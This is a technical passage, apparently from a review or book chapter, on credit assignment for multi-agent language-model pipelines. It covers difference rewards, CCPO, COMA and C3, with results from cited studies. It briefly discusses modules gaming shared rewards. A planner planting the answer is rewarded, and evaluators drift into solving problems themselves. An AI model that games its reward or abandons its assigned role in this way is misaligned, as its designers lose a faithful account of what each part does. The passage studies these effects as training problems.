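At each stage $t$ of a run, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}$ steps and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}$. The number of critical steps is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 15, the stage takes 16 critical steps, whereas an agent working alone would need about 37 steps for the same work. Moonshot chose many training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time within the limit, so an orchestrator that did not delegate would often be too slow to get the right answer.

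Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. On broad search tasks, the trained system scored 79.0 on F1, a measure that combines completeness and precision, compared with 72.8 for a single agent, and it was up to 4.5 times as fast. The published training curves come from the full method, so they do not separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the step limit.

Frozen sub-agents never improve at their jobs. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research system that trains the main agent and its sub-agents together and divides the team's advantage according to how much each sub-agent's report contributed.

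An orchestrator can also stop delegating because it cannot yet delegate properly. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to call tools and three larger models using a strict format. When reinforcement learning began from the untrained model, most calls failed, so runs that delegated seldom earned a reward. The orchestrator gradually shifted to answering directly in a single turn. The reward may have encouraged this further, because a run could earn as much for being short and cheap (up to 1) as for a correct answer.

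The failed calls were worthless, so credit was assigned correctly, and answering directly was the better choice until the orchestrator could make valid calls. Yuan and colleagues solved the problem by training the model on 4,470 successful runs before reinforcement learning, including some in which it recovered from a failed call. The resulting system averaged 70.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 66.9% for the best of the larger models, using a majority vote over eight answers, and 56.7% for the small model with tools but no training.

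### When one agent does as well

Sometimes the incentive to work alone persists. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of parallel sub-agents at building whole code repositories. The team scored slightly higher at several times the cost. The single agent closed part of the gap when the researchers had it check its own work or start again with a fresh context. If the reward penalized computation, an orchestrator might well be right to stop delegating on such tasks. But on three hard tasks with budgets of up to 20 hours, the team eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except when the team's code broke.

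Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made the comparison with trained teams. Using shared reward, they trained three workflows, each once with one set of weights for all roles and once with separate weights for each type of role. In the first workflow, an evaluator can send a generator's answer back for revision. In the second, three voters answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers. In the third, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution and a synthesizer produces the final answer.

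The table shows the best accuracy, in percent, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For the last column, the researchers trained one model alone and then put it in every role.

| Workflow | Untrained | Trained, shared weights | Trained, separate weights | One model trained alone, used in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
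| Voters and aggregator | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |

The model trained alone scored 49.9% when it answered once. Training the voters together therefore gained almost nothing over training one model, and training the orchestrator's team together was worse than filling its roles with that model. Only the generator and evaluator with separate weights did clearly better, and their lead disappeared when the single model could write answers twice as long and scored 57.4%. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

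A designer who judged the generator in that workflow only on its first attempts could easily mistake cooperation for free-riding. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the accuracy of its first attempts fell from 47% before training to 40%, while the accuracy of the final answers rose from 48% to 75%. The generator had learned to leave many first attempts unfinished and complete them after the evaluator sent them back.

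At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule that retried every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained evaluator. The aggregator in the voting workflow ended up close to a plain majority vote. A few lines of code could have replaced either module, but both still contributed, because each had learned the rule its workflow needed.

### Shared and separate weights

Teams with separate weights usually learned faster and peaked higher, but several then got worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter voting team fell from 50.9% at training step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. The 4-billion-parameter one fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. The shared-weight version of the smaller team had its best result, 46.5%, at step 300.

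Zeng and colleagues trace the decline to the voters. All three voters share the same weights, so those weights received three updates per training step while the aggregator's received one. The voters' outputs became more random and hit the length limit more often. When the researchers merged the three updates into one, the team of agents learned just as quickly and did not decline during the test.

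With shared weights, the problem was instead that the voters learned slowly. The trainer averaged each output's loss over its own tokens, so an aggregator's short verdict could affect the weights as much as a voter's long solution, or more. When longer outputs counted for more in the loss, the team reached most of the gain in 136 steps instead of 281, but it then declined as the teams with separate weights had.

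In an earlier version of their study, Zeng and colleagues described roles blending into each other under shared weights. Some evaluators began to solve the mathematics problem again at length instead of judging the answer, and on programming tasks some wrote code instead of giving a verdict. An aggregator that was supposed to state a choice began to write long justifications. The researchers suggested that the habits of the role with the strongest influence on the shared weights had spread to the others. The main text of the revised paper no longer gives this explanation, but the cases suggest another route to role absorption, in which an evaluator might start solving problems because it shares weights with a solver, even if doing so earns no extra reward.

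Zeng and colleagues also used the voting team to test credit directly. At the smaller team's peak, about 19% of the voters' wrong answers earned a reward because the final answer was right. They then trained a version in which each voter's reward depended only on its own answer, which eliminated this error. The voters still ended up less accurate than the model trained alone, and the team still declined late in training. Shared reward had increased the voters' late shortfall but had not caused it.

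## Difference rewards: credit by removing or replacing a module

Zeng and colleagues could reward each voter for its own answer because a checker can mark every voter's answer. Most modules write text that no checker can mark, such as sub-questions or search queries. A difference reward gives such a module its own score by comparing two runs of the pipeline. One uses the module's actual output and the other puts a default in its place:

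$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $z$ is what all the modules do, $G$ is the team's reward, $z_{-i}$ is what every module except $i$ does, and $c_i$ is the default for module $i$, such as an empty message. If the solver names Sadi Carnot with the planner's sub-questions but fails with only the original question, the planner's difference reward is $1 - 0 = 1$. If the solver succeeds both ways, the reward is 0. If the sub-questions cause the solver to fail when it would have succeeded without them, the reward is $-1$.

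The formula comes from games in which all players move at once, so removing one player's move leaves the others unchanged. In a pipeline, however, the solver reacts to the planner. If the trainer deleted the plan but kept the solver's old reply, the answer would not change and the planner would always earn 0. The trainer therefore has to run the solver again, so $z_{-i}$ stands for how the other modules behave, not the exact text they wrote.

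### Alignment with the team's reward

In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked how to reward each member of a large system so that the whole system does well when every member pursues its own reward. They required that any change by one member that raises its own reward must also raise the team's. The difference reward meets this condition. If module $i$ switches from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ while the others behave as before, its reward changes by

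$$\big[G(z_{-i}, z_i') - G(z_{-i}, c_i)\big] - \big[G(z_{-i}, z_i) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)\big] = G(z_{-i}, z_i') - G(z_{-i}, z_i).$$

Module $i$'s output does not affect the default run, so that run cancels, and the module's reward and the team's reward rise or fall by the same amount.

The same cancellation works for any subtracted term that does not depend on module $i$'s output. Shared reward subtracts nothing, so it is aligned too, and alignment is no reason to prefer difference rewards. If planting answers raises the team's reward, it raises the planner's difference reward by the same amount.

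### A clearer signal

The case for difference rewards is that a module can learn from them faster. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, measure this with a ratio they call learnability. In slightly simplified notation, for a reward $U$ and two possible moves $a$ and $b$ by module $i$, it is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid z_i = a] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid z_i = b]\,\big|}{\sqrt{\text{average over } z_i \text{ of } \mathrm{Var}(U \mid z_i)}}.$$

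The numerator is the difference the module's own choice makes. The denominator is the noise that remains after the module has chosen, and most of it comes from the other modules.

Suppose 100 modules each do a separate subtask, each succeeds half the time, and the team's reward is the number of successes. One module's success adds 1 to the reward, but the other 99 make the reward vary with a standard deviation of about 5, so learnability under shared reward is about 0.2. If failure is the default, the other 99 results appear in both terms of the difference reward and cancel, leaving exactly 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

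The subtraction cancels less noise when the modules are language models, because the solver samples its text at random and the two runs also differ by chance. If the solver succeeds 60% of the time with a plan and 40% without one, and the two runs are independent, the variance of the difference is $0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$, twice the variance of the terminal reward alone. The subtraction still removes variation between questions, since a very easy question gives $1 - 1$ and a very hard one gives $0 - 0$, but GRPO's group comparison already does this.

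### What the default measures

Wolpert and Tumer called their reward the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Instead of removing the module, the calculation can replace its action with a default one. They tested different defaults on a problem in which each player chooses a night to visit a bar that is dull when nearly empty and unpleasant when crowded. One default was staying at home. Another was an average move, such as attending a third of each of three nights. No player could do that, but the formula for the team's enjoyment still gives it a value.

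Wolpert and Tumer report that the average move almost always led to a much better result for the team. They explain this by deriving that, under mild approximations, the least noisy quantity to subtract is the team's expected reward over the module's own usual moves, with the other modules' moves fixed. They call the resulting reward the Aristocrat Utility. In practice, its average depends on how often the module currently makes each move, which changes as soon as the module learns from the new reward. A fixed average move avoids this problem.

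The designer of a language-model pipeline can't average three plans, so they have to choose a real message as the replacement. The table shows how much this choice matters, assuming that the planner's actual plan gives the solver a 70% chance of success.

| Default | Success with the default | Planner's average credit | What the credit measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty message, when the solver cannot see the original question | 0% | 0.7 | The whole of the team's reward |
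| The original question, passed on unchanged | 40% | 0.3 | The value of splitting the question |
| A typical plan by the same planner | 60% | 0.1 | How much better this plan is than usual |

A plan that raised the solver's chance to 80% would earn 0.1 more in every row. The default therefore does not affect which plan is best for a given question, but it does affect how the planner's credit compares with the solver's and how the planner's credit compares across questions. Counterfactual baselines use the default in the last row and estimate the average from the module's own alternatives.

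### Redundant and complementary modules

Suppose two readers answer the same question, and the pipeline gets a reward of 1 if either is right. When both are right, removing either one leaves the reward at 1, so each gets a difference reward of $1 - 1 = 0$, even though removing both would reduce the reward to 0. Now suppose the pipeline needs both modules, as when one finds the year and the other finds who was president then. Removing either reduces the reward to 0, so each gets a difference reward of $1 - 0 = 1$, and the credits add up to twice the team's reward.

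A difference reward of zero can still be the right incentive. If each reader is independently right 80% of the time, the first reader's answer matters only in the 20% of runs in which the second is wrong. Averaged over all runs, being right raises the first reader's difference reward by 0.2, the same amount it adds to the team's reward. Training still favours right answers, but it has fewer informative runs to learn from. If the second reader is always right, the first gets a difference reward of zero whatever it does and may gradually stop doing its task.

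The zeros are more misleading to someone deciding which modules to keep, because they seem to show that both readers are dispensable. One fix is to remove the two together as well as separately, which shows that the pair contributed 1. Another is to remove them one after the other. The first removal leaves the score unchanged and the second lowers it by 1, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each reader 0.5, its Shapley value. Averaging over the first reader's own answers instead of removing it does not help, because they all score 1 while the second reader is right.

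### Results before language models

Tumer and Wolpert tested difference rewards on the task of choosing a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancelled out. Each device had its own agent, which decided whether to include it. With 100 agents, those trained on the shared reward struggled to learn, while those trained on the Aristocrat Utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the Aristocrat Utility outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to 20. The choice of default mattered a great deal in this task, because the version with a fixed default improved only about as fast as random choice as the number of devices grew.

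*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) applied the method to a simulator of American airspace. Each agent controlled a point on the aircraft's routes and set how far apart aircraft had to stay when passing through it. A larger gap relieved congestion further along but delayed the aircraft behind. The team's reward penalised both delay and congestion. Agents with individual rewards, either difference rewards or estimates of them, reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that shared one reward. The study also tested estimates because the simulator took seconds to find the aircraft counts for a counterfactual, whereas computing the penalties from those counts took microseconds. Their later study, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, also let agents reroute aircraft and hold them on the ground, and reports a reduction of up to 80%.

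Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, combined difference rewards with REINFORCE. They considered the choice of a default action problematic, so they subtracted the average reward over the agent's own actions instead. In one test, rovers on a 10-by-10 grid had to spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. When the trainer could compute the differences exactly, the rovers learned well at every team size. When it had to predict the rewards with a neural network, they did worse as the team grew, but still better than with COMA, an earlier method that predicts the total future reward of each joint action. In larger teams, the network's predictions also became less accurate for situations the rovers seldom met, which counterfactuals often involve.

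Castellini and colleagues also give a proof that their subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it holds only if an agent's action does not affect later situations. Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms and then earns 1 in the left room or 0 in the right one, whatever it does there. Comparing its actions inside each room gives a difference of 0 in both, so the agent gets no signal to choose the left room. A trainer would make the same mistake with a planner if it compared the solver's possible replies to one plan but never compared that plan with another.

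### Removing the Thinker

In March 2026, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* brought credit by removal to a pair of language models. The method, CCPO, trains a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning about a mathematics problem, and a Solver, which reads the problem and the reasoning and gives the final answer. For each problem, the trainer samples four joint runs and four more in which the Solver answers alone. The Thinker's raw credit in joint run $j$ is

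$$\Delta_1^{(j)} = R_{\text{joint}}^{(j)} - R_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}.$$

The trainer standardises this credit using running averages and squashes it into the range from $-1$ to 1. It then compares the result with the credits from the other three runs on the same problem, as GRPO does.

The Solver has no matching counterfactual, because removing it leaves no final answer. If a missing answer counted as 0, the Solver's difference reward would simply be the joint reward. CCPO instead gives the Solver a weighted average of the standardised joint and solo rewards. The weight on the joint reward is

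$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu_\Delta/\sigma_\Delta}},$$

where $\mu_\Delta$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the Thinker's credit. A Thinker that adds nothing on average gets a weight of one half, and a more helpful one gets more. The weight may not move far in practice. If the Thinker raised success by 5 percentage points and its credit had a standard deviation of 0.5, $g$ would be about 0.52.

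The solo run does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so its reward is a valid baseline for the Thinker. The paper proves that subtracting this reward reduces noise if it is closer to the ideal baseline than 0 is. However, GRPO with shared reward already uses the group's average as its baseline, not 0, so CCPO's solo rewards can add noise. Suppose all four joint runs succeed and the Solver alone succeeds in three of its four attempts. Shared reward gives every Thinker message an advantage of 0. CCPO gives three of them about $-0.58$ and the fourth $+1.73$, although these advantages differ only because of the solo attempt the trainer paired with each message. The paper describes a redundant Thinker as getting zero credit, but the group comparison can turn that zero into a negative advantage.

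The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, after training on 7,500 similar ones. For the last column, the researchers removed the Thinker from the system that CCPO had trained.

| Model in both roles | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
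| Qwen2.5, 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | – |

CCPO was ahead for all four models, but by only 5 to 11 problems out of 500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an accuracy measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the two methods were equally good, CCPO would lead in all four comparisons about 1 time in 16. CCPO also needs the solo runs, so the two methods did not use the same amount of computation.

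On other mathematics tests, CCPO scored higher in 9 of 14 comparisons and shared reward in 5. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 57.5% with shared reward and 45.0% with CCPO, but the other three models scored 10 to 15 points higher with CCPO. Shared reward also won on AIME25 for the two models that had results from both methods, though by only one or two problems out of 30, and on Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese examination problems, for two of the four models. The researchers repeated part of the study with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. In that repeat, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 87.0% on MATH500 with shared reward and 84.4% with CCPO, while the smallest Qwen model gained 1.4 points from CCPO.

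Removing the Thinker lowered accuracy by 4.6 points for the smallest model and by about 1.5 points for the two others tested, so the Solver made some use of the Thinker's text, at least in the smallest system. The systems trained with shared reward were not given the same test, so it is unclear whether CCPO made the Thinker more useful. For Llama and the larger Qwen2.5, the CCPO-trained Solver working alone scored slightly higher than the complete pair trained with shared reward. Some of CCPO's lead may therefore have come from a better Solver. The drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the Thinker kept to its role, since removing a Thinker that wrote out complete solutions would also lower accuracy.

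### What deleting a message changes

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removal measures the wrong thing. They want to know a message's advantage over the module's usual messages in the same situation. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected terminal reward after message $a$, $Q(\varnothing)$ the expected reward after a deleted message, and $V$ the average of $Q$ over the messages the module usually writes. Then

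$$Q(a) - Q(\varnothing) = \big[Q(a) - V\big] + \big[V - Q(\varnothing)\big].$$

The first bracket is the advantage. The second, called the ablation bias $B$, is the same for every message the module could have written at that point. Deletion therefore preserves the ranking of those messages but shifts all their credits by the same offset. More runs make the estimate of the offset more precise but do not reduce the offset.

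Their Proposition 1 relates the offset to what the downstream module reads:

$$|B| \le \mathrm{osc}(V_j) \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{pres}}, P_{\text{abl}}).$$

$P_{\text{pres}}$ and $P_{\text{abl}}$ are the probability distributions of the downstream module's input with the message present and with it deleted. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no input in common. $V_j$ is the expected reward given the downstream module's input, and $\mathrm{osc}(V_j)$ is the gap between its highest and lowest values. If the downstream module reads the message word for word and the upstream module never sends a blank, TV is 1. The bound then limits the offset only to the largest difference that any change of input could make, so the offset's actual size must be measured.

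The offset is a bias only if the goal is to estimate the advantage. To decide whether a planner is worth having at all, a designer needs the comparison with no planner. Even then, deleting the plan can mislead, because it puts the solver in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose a solver succeeds 40% of the time when prompted to answer alone, but 25% of the time when its prompt mentions a plan and the plan is blank. Deleting the plan then gives the planner 0.15 of extra credit because the blank confuses the solver. Training the solver to answer alone, or switching to a prompt that does not mention a plan, should reduce this effect.

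Chen, Sun and colleagues measured the offset in a chain where a Reasoner writes a plan, an Actor works out a solution and a Verifier gives the final answer. All three roles used the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without further training. For each of 150 MATH500 problems, they sampled four messages from the Reasoner and ran the rest of the chain four times from each. They then compared the average reward with the average from runs where the Reasoner's message was blank. Using a fixed placeholder instead of a blank message made no detectable difference.

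They first took the 75 problems on which the Reasoner's choice of message most affected the final answer. On 52 of these, the four messages earned different average rewards. The offset on those 52 averaged $+0.02$, but its typical size, ignoring the sign, was 0.20, and the middle half of the values ran from $-0.08$ to $+0.19$. On the other 23, all four messages earned the same average reward, and the offset was exactly 0 in 22 cases. Across all 150 problems, the typical size was about 0.16.

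Deletion thus gave the Reasoner too much credit on some problems and too little on others, with almost no overall bias in either direction. The true offsets are probably smaller than these figures because the estimates are noisy. A success rate of one half, estimated from 16 runs, is typically off by about 0.1, and the runs with a blank message add more noise.

The offset matters when someone compares credits from different situations. A designer who cuts the module with the lowest credit may cut one that scored low because the others handle its absence well. A trainer that pools credits across questions can reinforce a message because deletion did unusual damage on that question. In a plain policy gradient, this evens out over many samples because the offset acts as a baseline. The problem affects modules late in a chain more than the first one, because they read different text in each run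 and their offset changes with it.

The offset does little harm to CCPO's Thinker, which acts first. All the messages in its group respond to the same problem, so a shared offset largely cancels when the trainer compares them. But the same comparison also cancels the Solver's average success without the Thinker. Averaging the four solo rewards before subtracting them would remove the noise from chance pairings, but it would leave the Thinker's advantages nearly the same as under shared reward.

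## Counterfactual baselines: credit against what the module might have said

CCPO compares a Thinker's message with no message at all. A counterfactual baseline compares the message with others the Thinker might have written in the same situation. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) bases a training method called COMA on this comparison. COMA was designed for games in which all agents move at once and each picks from a short list of actions.

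### How COMA works

In COMA, each agent has an actor, a network that chooses the agent's action from what that agent can observe. A single central critic, used only during training, takes the state of the whole game and every agent's action as input. It learns to predict $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$, the expected future reward when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{u}$ in state $s$.

To credit agent $a$, the trainer holds the other agents' actions fixed and reads off the critic's value for each action that $a$ could have taken. It then averages these values, weighting each by the probability that $a$ would have chosen that action. This average is the counterfactual baseline, and the agent's advantage is

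$$A^a(s,\mathbf{u}) = Q(s,\mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{u}^{-a},u')\big).$$

Here $\tau^a$ is what agent $a$ has observed and done so far, $\pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)$ is its probability of choosing action $u'$, and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is what the other agents did.

Suppose an agent can fire at a weak enemy or a strong one, and picks the weak one 75% of the time. Its partner fires half the time and otherwise idles. The critic's values might be as follows.

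| Partner | $Q$ if the agent fires at the weak enemy | $Q$ if it fires at the strong enemy | Baseline | Advantage, weak | Advantage, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 10 | 6 | 9 | +1 | −3 |
| Idles | 4 | 0 | 3 | +1 | −3 |

An ordinary baseline would be 6, the average over everything both agents might do. Firing at the weak enemy would then have an advantage of −2 whenever the partner idled, even though it was the better choice. These errors cancel over many samples, but COMA removes them from each sample.

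The critic also has to be small enough to train. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, too many for a network with one output per joint action. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and returns one value for each of the remaining agent's ten actions, so a single pass gives all the critic values used in the formula.

### Why the baseline adds no bias

The counterfactual baseline $b$ varies with the other agents' actions but not with agent $a$'s own, and the others choose without seeing what $a$ does. The identity for a single model's baseline therefore carries over:

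$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)\big] = \sum_s d(s) \sum_{\mathbf{u}^{-a}} \pi(\mathbf{u}^{-a})\, b(s,\mathbf{u}^{-a}) \sum_{u^a} \nabla_\theta \pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a) = 0,$$

where $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs. The innermost sum is again the gradient of 1. The result holds even if the critic is wrong, since any function of $s$ and $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ would drop out in the same way. A wrong critic does its damage through the other term, $Q(s,\mathbf{u})$, which does depend on the agent's own action.

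With an accurate critic, each agent's expected update is then the same as under shared reward. Foerster and colleagues use this to prove that COMA converges to a local maximum of the team's expected reward, provided the critic has a suitable form and learns faster than the actors. Like shared reward, COMA therefore moves the planner towards planting answers if that raises the team's reward.

### Compared with a difference reward

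Foerster and colleagues started from difference rewards, which require a default action and a simulator that can replay a situation once for each agent with that agent's action changed. They wanted to avoid both requirements. They found the default action hard to choose in many applications. Their test case, the strategy game StarCraft, could not be reset to an arbitrary moment, so they had the critic predict the outcomes instead.

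COMA's advantage has the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's Aristocrat Utility, whose average changes as soon as the agent learns from it. If the agent stores an estimate of each action's utility, those estimates go out of date when its behaviour changes. COMA uses the average only for the current update and recomputes it for the next one.

Because the average follows the agent's current policy, the agent's advantages always average zero. In the example above, $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. A planner that doubles the solver's success rate and a planner that adds nothing both get an average credit of zero, so a designer cannot use COMA's credits to decide which modules to keep. A difference reward with an empty default would give the two planners different credit.

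An agent that always takes the same action gets a credit of exactly zero. Foerster and colleagues count this as an advantage because updates shrink as the agents settle down, which makes training steadier. But it also means that a solver that has settled into blank replies gets no push to start working again. As with other policy-gradient methods, the solver has to write a real reply occasionally before training can reinforce one.

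### COMA's record in games

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as that unit could shoot, and all agents shared a reward for damage, kills and victory. To isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, they also trained a version with the same kind of central critic that subtracted the expected reward of the state, as in the ordinary baseline above. Mean win rates, in percent, over 35 training runs per method were:

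| Battle | Independent agents (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA had the highest average of the trained methods in every battle. Its lead over the ordinary baseline was 4 to 10 points, though in the first battle the lead was within the margin of error. In the last battle, a rule that made the units run forward and attack one enemy at a time won more often than COMA.

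Later comparisons were much less favourable to COMA. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks. COMA was among the worst on most of them and competitive on only one of the five StarCraft tasks. Another algorithm, MAA2C, has a central critic that predicts the expected reward of the state without using the agents' actions. COMA had beaten a method of this kind in all four of the original battles, but MAA2C scored higher than COMA on all 19 tasks outside the simple matrix games.

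The gap was largest where rewards were rare. In a simulated warehouse where four robots earn a reward only for a completed delivery, COMA scored 1.16 and MAA2C scored 32.50. Even agents that learned independently, each treating the others as part of the environment, scored 26.34. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each group of tasks, so bad settings are unlikely to explain the gap. They found very high variance in COMA's counterfactual advantages, and they suggest that a critic that takes joint actions as input needs more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides.

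Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out where some of this variance comes from. They compared two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient with one that averages out what the other agents do, and proved upper limits on the extra variance:

$$\text{no baseline: } \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \neq i} \varepsilon_j^2, \qquad \text{COMA: } \frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\, \varepsilon_i^2.$$

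$B_i$ is the largest possible size of the gradient of the agent's log-probability, $\varepsilon_j$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action by agent $j$, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Without a baseline, the limit grows with the number of other agents. COMA's limit does not, but it still depends on how much agent $i$'s own choice can matter.

Their numerical example shows the remaining problem. An agent has three actions with values of 2, 1 and 100, and chooses them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. COMA's baseline is

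$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11.7,$$

so the third action has an advantage of 88.3. The agent seldom tries this action, and when it does, the update is enormous. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline with the least variance, which gives more weight to actions whose log-probability has a large gradient. In this example those are the two rare actions, and the baseline rises to about 43.7. They report that the variance of the update falls from 1,015 to 673, while its average stays the same. On three easy StarCraft maps, the new baseline made COMA's training steadier and its final reward higher. They did not try COMA on the harder maps, where it was already known to do badly.

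*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents and also found COMA's overall performance among the lowest. In one kitchen task, where agents earn a reward only for delivering soup, COMA scored 0.2 and MAA2C 286.8. COMA was competitive in Spread, where agents earn more the closer they stay to a set of landmarks, and scored slightly higher than MAA2C with four or five agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings for COMA, so tuning might have narrowed some of the gaps.

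A pipeline that earns a single reward for its final answer is more like the warehouse and kitchen tasks than like Spread. COMA's record therefore gives little reason to use a learned critic in pipelines. It is weaker evidence about the counterfactual comparison itself, because the critic's errors and the noise from the agent's own choices can hide the benefit of a good baseline.

### From moves to messages

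A StarCraft unit facing five enemies has about a dozen possible actions, so COMA can average the values of all of them. If a planner writes a sub-question of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{100}$ possible messages, nearly all of them gibberish. That is too many to list, but the average can be estimated from a few messages sampled from the planner, which produces sensible messages in roughly the right proportions. Sampling is also used outside language models. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates COMA's baseline from sampled actions and gives each agent a separate advantage for each objective.

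Sampling provides alternative plans, but a critic would still have to estimate their values. To do that, it would have to read each plan and predict whether the solver will succeed with it, which may be nearly as hard as solving the problem. COMA also holds the other agents' actions fixed, whereas a solver has to write a new reply to each plan.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues solve both problems by running the alternatives instead of predicting their outcomes. Unlike a game of StarCraft, a pipeline that communicates only in text can return to an earlier moment, because its record contains everything the next module will read. Their method, C3, restores the run just before a chosen message and samples $n$ alternatives from the module that wrote it. For each alternative $a_j$, the later modules finish the run $c$ times, writing new text each time. The average reward of these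 runs, $\hat{Q}_j$, is the estimated value of the message. Its credit is the difference between this value and the average for the other alternatives:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

(The average on the right gives more weight to alternatives with more runs.) Suppose the trainer samples four messages from the planner for the question about the Eiffel Tower and finishes the run four times from each message.

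| Planner's message | Correct answers out of 4 | Average success rate of the other messages | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the tower opened, then who was president that year | 3 | 0.58 | +0.17 |
| Asks when construction began, then who was president that year | 1 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| Passes on the original question | 2 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| Asks whether Sadi Carnot was president when the tower opened | 4 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

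The message that plants the answer gets the most credit, and rightly so if the solver really does succeed most often with it.

C3 also avoids the offset that deleting a message introduces, because every alternative is a real message of the kind the next module normally reads.

### When C3 is unbiased

Chen and colleagues prove that C3's credit equals the message's true advantage on average, under certain conditions. The main one is that the record of the run must contain everything that affects what happens next. If $\tau$ is the record up to the message, $S$ is the complete state of the system at that moment, and $Y$ is everything the later modules write, the condition is

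$$P\big(Y, R \mid \text{insert } a,\ \tau\big) = P\big(Y, R \mid \text{insert } a,\ S\big)$$

for every message $a$ under evaluation. In words, continuing from the record gives the same probabilities for the later text and the reward $R$ as continuing from the system itself.

The condition holds automatically if each module reads only the question, the earlier messages and a fixed prompt. A pipeline with tools must also save their outputs, any stored memory and any decision about which module acts next. Random steps, such as a tool that returns a random sample, are allowed as long as the rerun draws them afresh with the same probabilities. The guarantee fails when the record omits something relevant. For example, if a module has deleted a file, restoring the text does not bring the file back, so the alternatives start from a different state than the original did.

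The trainer must also draw the alternatives independently from the same version of the module that produced the original run, and the continuations of different alternatives must be independent. Given all the conditions, the average reward after message $a_j$ is an unbiased estimate of that message's value. The other alternatives are independent draws from the module's distribution of messages, so their average reward is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward before the module chooses a message. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage.

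The number of continuations must also not depend on their results. Suppose a message leads to success half the time, and the trainer runs at most two continuations but saves computation by stopping after a success. The average result is 1 with probability 0.5, 0.5 with probability 0.25, and 0 with probability 0.25. The estimate is therefore 0.625 on average, which overstates the true success rate of 0.5.

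Even when all the conditions hold, the credit is correct only given how the later modules currently behave, so C3 does not remove a module's temporary incentive to take over another module's job.

### How well C3 ranks messages

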